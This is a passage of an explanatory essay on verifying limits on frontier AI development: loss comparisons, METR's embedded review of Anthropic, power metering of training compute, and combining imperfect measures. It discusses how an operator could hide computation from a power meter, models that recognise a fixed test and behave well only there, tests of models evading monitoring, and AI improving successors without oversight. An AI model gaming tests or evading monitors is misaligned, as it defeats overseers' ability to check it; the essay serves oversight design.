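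Even with better data, there may be too few models to detect avoidance. If five models would normally fall within a factor of two below a threshold, ten or more would appear there by chance about 3% of the time. A smaller cluster would be hard to distinguish from chance. Outside estimates of compute are also too rough to place many models that precisely.

There is some evidence that developers do not always try to stay below score thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger safeguards to models that they had not shown to be over their own thresholds. However, they could still sell those models, and the compute thresholds in current law also impose duties without prohibiting anything. A ban would give developers a much stronger reason to stay just below the limit, as the Soviet Union apparently did when its largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan averaged about 150 kilotons, the treaty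 limit.

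## Checking the readings and combining several measures

A developer whose model is close to a capability limit benefits from a reading that makes the model look weaker, so someone else must be able to check that reading. Pretraining loss is hard to check, first because two companies' figures may not measure the same thing.

### Losses from different companies

Measuring loss per byte instead of per token removes the effect of different tokenizers (in English text, a byte is roughly one letter):

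$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss}}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}.$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the loss to bits, so a loss of 0.8 per token is about 1.15 bits per token. That is 0.29 bits per byte if the average token is 4 bytes long, and 0.38 if it is 3 bytes long. Two companies could both report a loss of 0.8 even though one model needs a third more space to store the same text.

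The conversion does not correct for differences between test texts. Anthropic's lowest published loss is 0.225 and OpenAI's is 0.732. If both companies had used the same text, their models had predicted it equally well, and OpenAI's tokens had averaged 4 bytes, Anthropic's tokens would average only 1.2 bytes, barely more than a letter. Tokens are usually much longer, so the companies must be using very different texts or different units.

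With OpenAI's help, Microsoft compared its MAI-2 Base directly with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman gives MAI-2 Base a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the same as the OpenAI model. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so the losses need no conversion. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test set a special case and expects comparisons with other companies to need different texts.

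OpenAI's text is a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. It is a poor common standard because OpenAI's models may be more familiar with the company's programming style than Microsoft's are, which would make MAI-2 look weaker than it is. A developer who knows the test text can also leave similar material out of training to keep the loss high. It would be safer for an outside evaluator to keep several texts secret, including some written after the models' training ended, and to run the models on them directly.

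The evaluator could also use those texts to test Toby Ord's suspicion that the way OpenAI measures loss produced the sharp bend in its curve. MAI-2 is a single point, so it provides no evidence about the bend. If OpenAI's older and newer models showed the same acceleration on several other texts, measurement error would be unlikely to explain it.

A limit on the speed of progress requires less comparability than a common ceiling does. thezvi argues that the change in loss between models in the same family matters most at first. A company can measure that change on its own text, provided it keeps the same text and tokenizer.

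### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator can run these tests only with access to the models, including those the company has not released. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

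METR's review of how fast Anthropic's models were improving was a separate project that began earlier, as Sam McCandlish explained in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The review ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. The team also saw measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for future models, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch republished in German.

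This access changed the result. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

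METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. From private figures that readers of the public version could not see, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

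Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure, but even the evaluators with full access could not tell which was correct. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

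### What the redactions cost

Anthropic could redact anything in the review that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

One of the gaps is the analysis of bottlenecks, such as shortages of compute or data, that might slow future progress. METR reported no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. But Infobae adds that METR's understanding of the question changed several times during the review and that METR is not confident in its answer. Other experts could usefully have challenged this conclusion, but they cannot see the evidence for it.

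McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to progress faster. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing a better training method could undermine the limit the evaluators are checking. A second team with the same access could repeat the analysis without publishing the method. For a simple limit, the evaluators could also publish only whether the reading was above or below it.

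Evaluators' independence matters more when nobody else can see the evidence. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey on the use of AI gave little evidence about the overall risk.

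The newer arrangement allows fewer redactions, but thezvi doubts that evaluators are getting fully employee-like access at Anthropic or at OpenAI, which made the same commitment, because both companies have intellectual property to protect. If evaluators cannot see every training run, they can confirm the readings they are shown but not that the list of models is complete.

### What a power meter can reveal

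An inspector checking training compute could rely less on the company's records by metering the power supply. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation an operator could hide from such a meter.

The energy used per operation varies widely. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the researchers measured up to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an operation on 32-bit numbers, and less than 0.8 for one on 8-bit integers that were all zero. Within a single number format, the energy varied by roughly a factor of two depending on the values being multiplied. An operator can run the declared work with little energy, let the inspector assume that it took more, and use the remaining energy for hidden work.

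Let $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ be the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, $r_{\text{hidden}}$ the lowest energy per hidden operation, $C$ the number of declared operations and $\Delta E$ the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything else. The energy reading then allows at most

$$C_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C + \Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}.$$

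The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The researchers take the smaller of the two limits, at the level of declared use that most favours a cheat, and divide it by what the machine could do in the whole period at full speed in the declared format. They call the result $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.5 means the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to half the machine's capacity.

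If the inspector trusts the meter and can confirm that the declared work ran in its declared format, $\beta$ is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a format that runs twice as fast. This worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, close to the 40% assumed earlier for ordinary training runs.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound, because the calculation assumes the best case for a cheating operator on every quantity at once. Nobody has shown that an operator could hide that much. In an experiment, the researchers hid 0.41 of a machine's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. If an inspector has only the meter and the format check, the most an operator could hide is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of a machine's capacity.

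Further checks and assumptions bring the bound down. Each row of the table keeps those above it.

| What the inspector can do or assumes | $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| Reads a trusted meter and confirms the declared work and its format | 1.16 |
| Re-runs the declared work on separate hardware, knowing the original chip's clock speed and memory use | 0.34 |
| Assumes hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model components tested | 0.071 |
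| Assumes the chip had work loaded in memory throughout, so its background power use was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Re-running the work narrows the range between $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$. The figure of 0.34 assumes that a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation remains between the two sets of hardware, but the researchers did not measure this difference across chip types. The figure also requires a way to observe the clock speed, because voltage changes with clock speed and alters the energy per operation. No method for observing it is ready to deploy, and without one $\beta$ stays at about 1.

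The largest proportional fall, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the cheat wants to do useful computation. Multiplying zeros takes the least energy per operation, but it is useless. Components of a real language model use at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, compared with 0.51 for multiplying zeros, so the same spare energy supports about a fifth as many operations. But the researchers tested only two configurations and do not claim that all useful computation takes as much energy.

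If these single-chip results applied to a data centre that could do $10^{27}$ operations during the inspection period, an operator could hide $4.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations by the method in the experiment. Even the tightest bound would allow $5.9 \times 10^{25}$ hidden operations, nearly six times the EU's threshold. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that the results extend to a whole facility, and leave that calculation to later work. Power readings can expose a large undeclared cluster, but they cannot by themselves show that a busy data centre stayed below a compute cap. Chip records, locked clock speeds or an antenna that detects the clock from outside could each remove some of the uncertainty.

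### When two measures are better than one

Suppose that each of two measures fails to detect 10% of the models that exceed a limit. If their failures are independent, both fail for only

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$$

of those models. But suppose that a single cause, such as a new way of training, defeats both measures in 8% of cases. Both then fail at least 8% of the time. If their remaining failures are independent, the total is about 8.04%, so the second measure has reduced the misses only from 10% to 8.04%.

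The benefit to a regulator of adding a measure therefore depends on what causes each measure to fail. The table shows whether four kinds of reading reflect different sources of extra capability.

| Source of extra capability | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Tests of named tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining methods | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More or better reinforcement learning | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
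| Training on a stronger model's answers | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Better tools or larger token budgets than the testers used | No | No | No | No |
| Great skill in one narrow field | No | Barely | Barely | Only if a test covers it |

Loss and an index complement each other fairly well, because the index reflects post-training gains that loss leaves out. An index and a set of task scores overlap much more, because the same weak scaffold can lower both. Adding a benchmark that the same testers run in the same way may cover more skills without making poor elicitation any less likely.

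OpenAI makes a similar case for combining imperfect measurements of alignment. It uses fixed tests, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that search for bad behaviour, and considers the three together stronger evidence than any one alone. These methods should fail for partly different reasons. For example, a model that recognises a fixed test and behaves well on it may still misbehave in real use, where the company can observe it.

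More measures also produce more false alarms. Suppose each measure wrongly flags 5% of the models that comply, and that false alarms are independent.

| Rule for acting | Violations missed | Compliant models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One measure raises an alarm | 10% | 5% |
| Either of two raises an alarm, independent failures | 1% | 9.75% |
| Either of two raises an alarm, shared cause for 8% | About 8% | 9.75% |
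| Both of two raise an alarm, independent failures | 19% | 0.25% |
| Any of five raises an alarm, independent failures | 0.001% | 22.6% |

If two models in every 100 exceed the limit, stopping any model flagged by either of two independent measures would nearly always catch both violators, but it would also stop about ten models that comply. Stopping only models flagged by both measures would almost eliminate these mistaken stops, but each violator would have a 19% chance of getting through.

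Which error is worse depends on what follows an alarm. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) weigh the two errors in deciding which uses of compute a cap should cover. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than exempt work that speeds up AI development. Counting everything would be simplest and hardest to evade, but they want companies to be able to use the rest of their compute for safety work. Too many false alarms would also hold up safety work.

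### Pachocki's and Kaplan's combinations

Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan proposes to rely on one number. Pachocki would base limits on perplexity "and other measurements", which he doesn't name. In OpenAI's post, he also asks developers to agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models and to look for flaws in the safety cases for those models before anyone uses them. But PYMNTS points out that he sets no first limit and no date.

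Kaplan starts from the danger he most wants to avoid, which is AI systems improving their successors without human oversight. He treats the drawbacks of loss as problems that a complete set of rules would have to mitigate.

Multiplying five miss rates together would greatly exaggerate the protection offered by the alternative that IT之家 reports, because only two of its five parts measure the model's abilities. These are the capability index and the tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Another part tracks how much AI speeds up the company's research. The last two are embedded auditors, who check the other readings, and a delay before the company uses a new model to develop the next one. The auditors need the delay because a human trial or a long search for unexpected abilities may take weeks, and the new model could otherwise be helping to build its successor before they finish.

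Anthropic has begun to publish company-level figures. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and contributed in some way to more than 90%. If the share that Claude leads rose quickly, regulators would have reason to test more often.

The oversight figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents. The rate could be low because the agents behave well or because the monitors miss violations. Evaluators could test which is true by planting known violations and counting how many the monitors catch, which is close to the direct test that Kaplan recommends.

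Kaplan's combination is stronger for enforcing a limit on finished models, because it counts gains from post-training and has somebody check the figures. Pachocki's has the advantage of giving a reading early, while the developer can still stop. A regulator could use both, relying on loss to decide when to bring in the evaluators and on the index and direct tests to decide what they examine. Both combinations could still miss skills that nobody has thought to test.

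### Triggers and proof

A false alarm does far less harm when a reading only starts an examination. A regulator can then act on any one of several alarms and use the examination to determine which models comply. If the reading has to prove that a model complies, it must support an upper bound and meet all the conditions for doing so.

Proving that a model exceeds a limit is easier than proving that it stays within the limit, since passing one fair test is enough. Regulators could therefore treat a clear success as conclusive and a failure as one piece of evidence among several.

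An early warning threshold can be useful even if crossing it doesn't prove danger. In its companion review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

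The case also shows why a company should not have to be certain before a trigger takes effect. Suppose the trigger were a doubling in the speed of progress. METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out. If the rule required proof, the company could carry on while people disputed the estimate. Using the upper end of the interval instead would start the examination at once. Some examinations would be unnecessary, so they have to be quick enough for companies to tolerate.

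### Margins and expiry dates

A result that places a model below a limit also becomes less reliable with time, because users find better ways to get work out of the same model. Let $c^*$ be the limit, $u$ the upper end of the estimate when the evaluator tests the model, and $g$ the rate at which later tools and prompts raise its capability. If $g$ is steady, the result remains valid for

$$T = \frac{c^* - u}{g}.$$

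Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch AI's public index, with an interval whose upper end is 165.8. A limit of 170 would therefore leave a margin of 4.2 points. If better tools added half a point a month, the result would stay valid for about eight months, and at one point a month, for about four. Evaluators would have to estimate the rate by re-testing older models with new tools. Since improvements can arrive suddenly, they should also test again whenever a much better scaffold appears.

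An expiry date helps only if somebody can act on it. A company can withdraw or restrict a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights. The original margin for an open model therefore has to cover whatever improvements people may make for as long as they use it.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI gives MMLU scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. A trigger at 80% would have flagged GPT-4, but later frontier models would have routinely set it off, so it would not have helped the regulator decide which ones needed the closest examination. Similarly, even a recently fitted curve relating loss to capability needs checking after any large change in post-training.

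Amodei's principles for US legislation would give outside evaluators a part in this continuing work. According to thezvi, the principles include risk assessments with independent audits, testing, and embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Checking would become a legal duty, so companies could not withdraw from it. thezvi supports the audits but asks who would carry them out and who would decide whether a report was good enough, since a company could satisfy the wording of such a law with a report that reveals very little. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the legislation. A developer whose model passed could then proceed, but the result would not prove in court that the developer had been careful enough.
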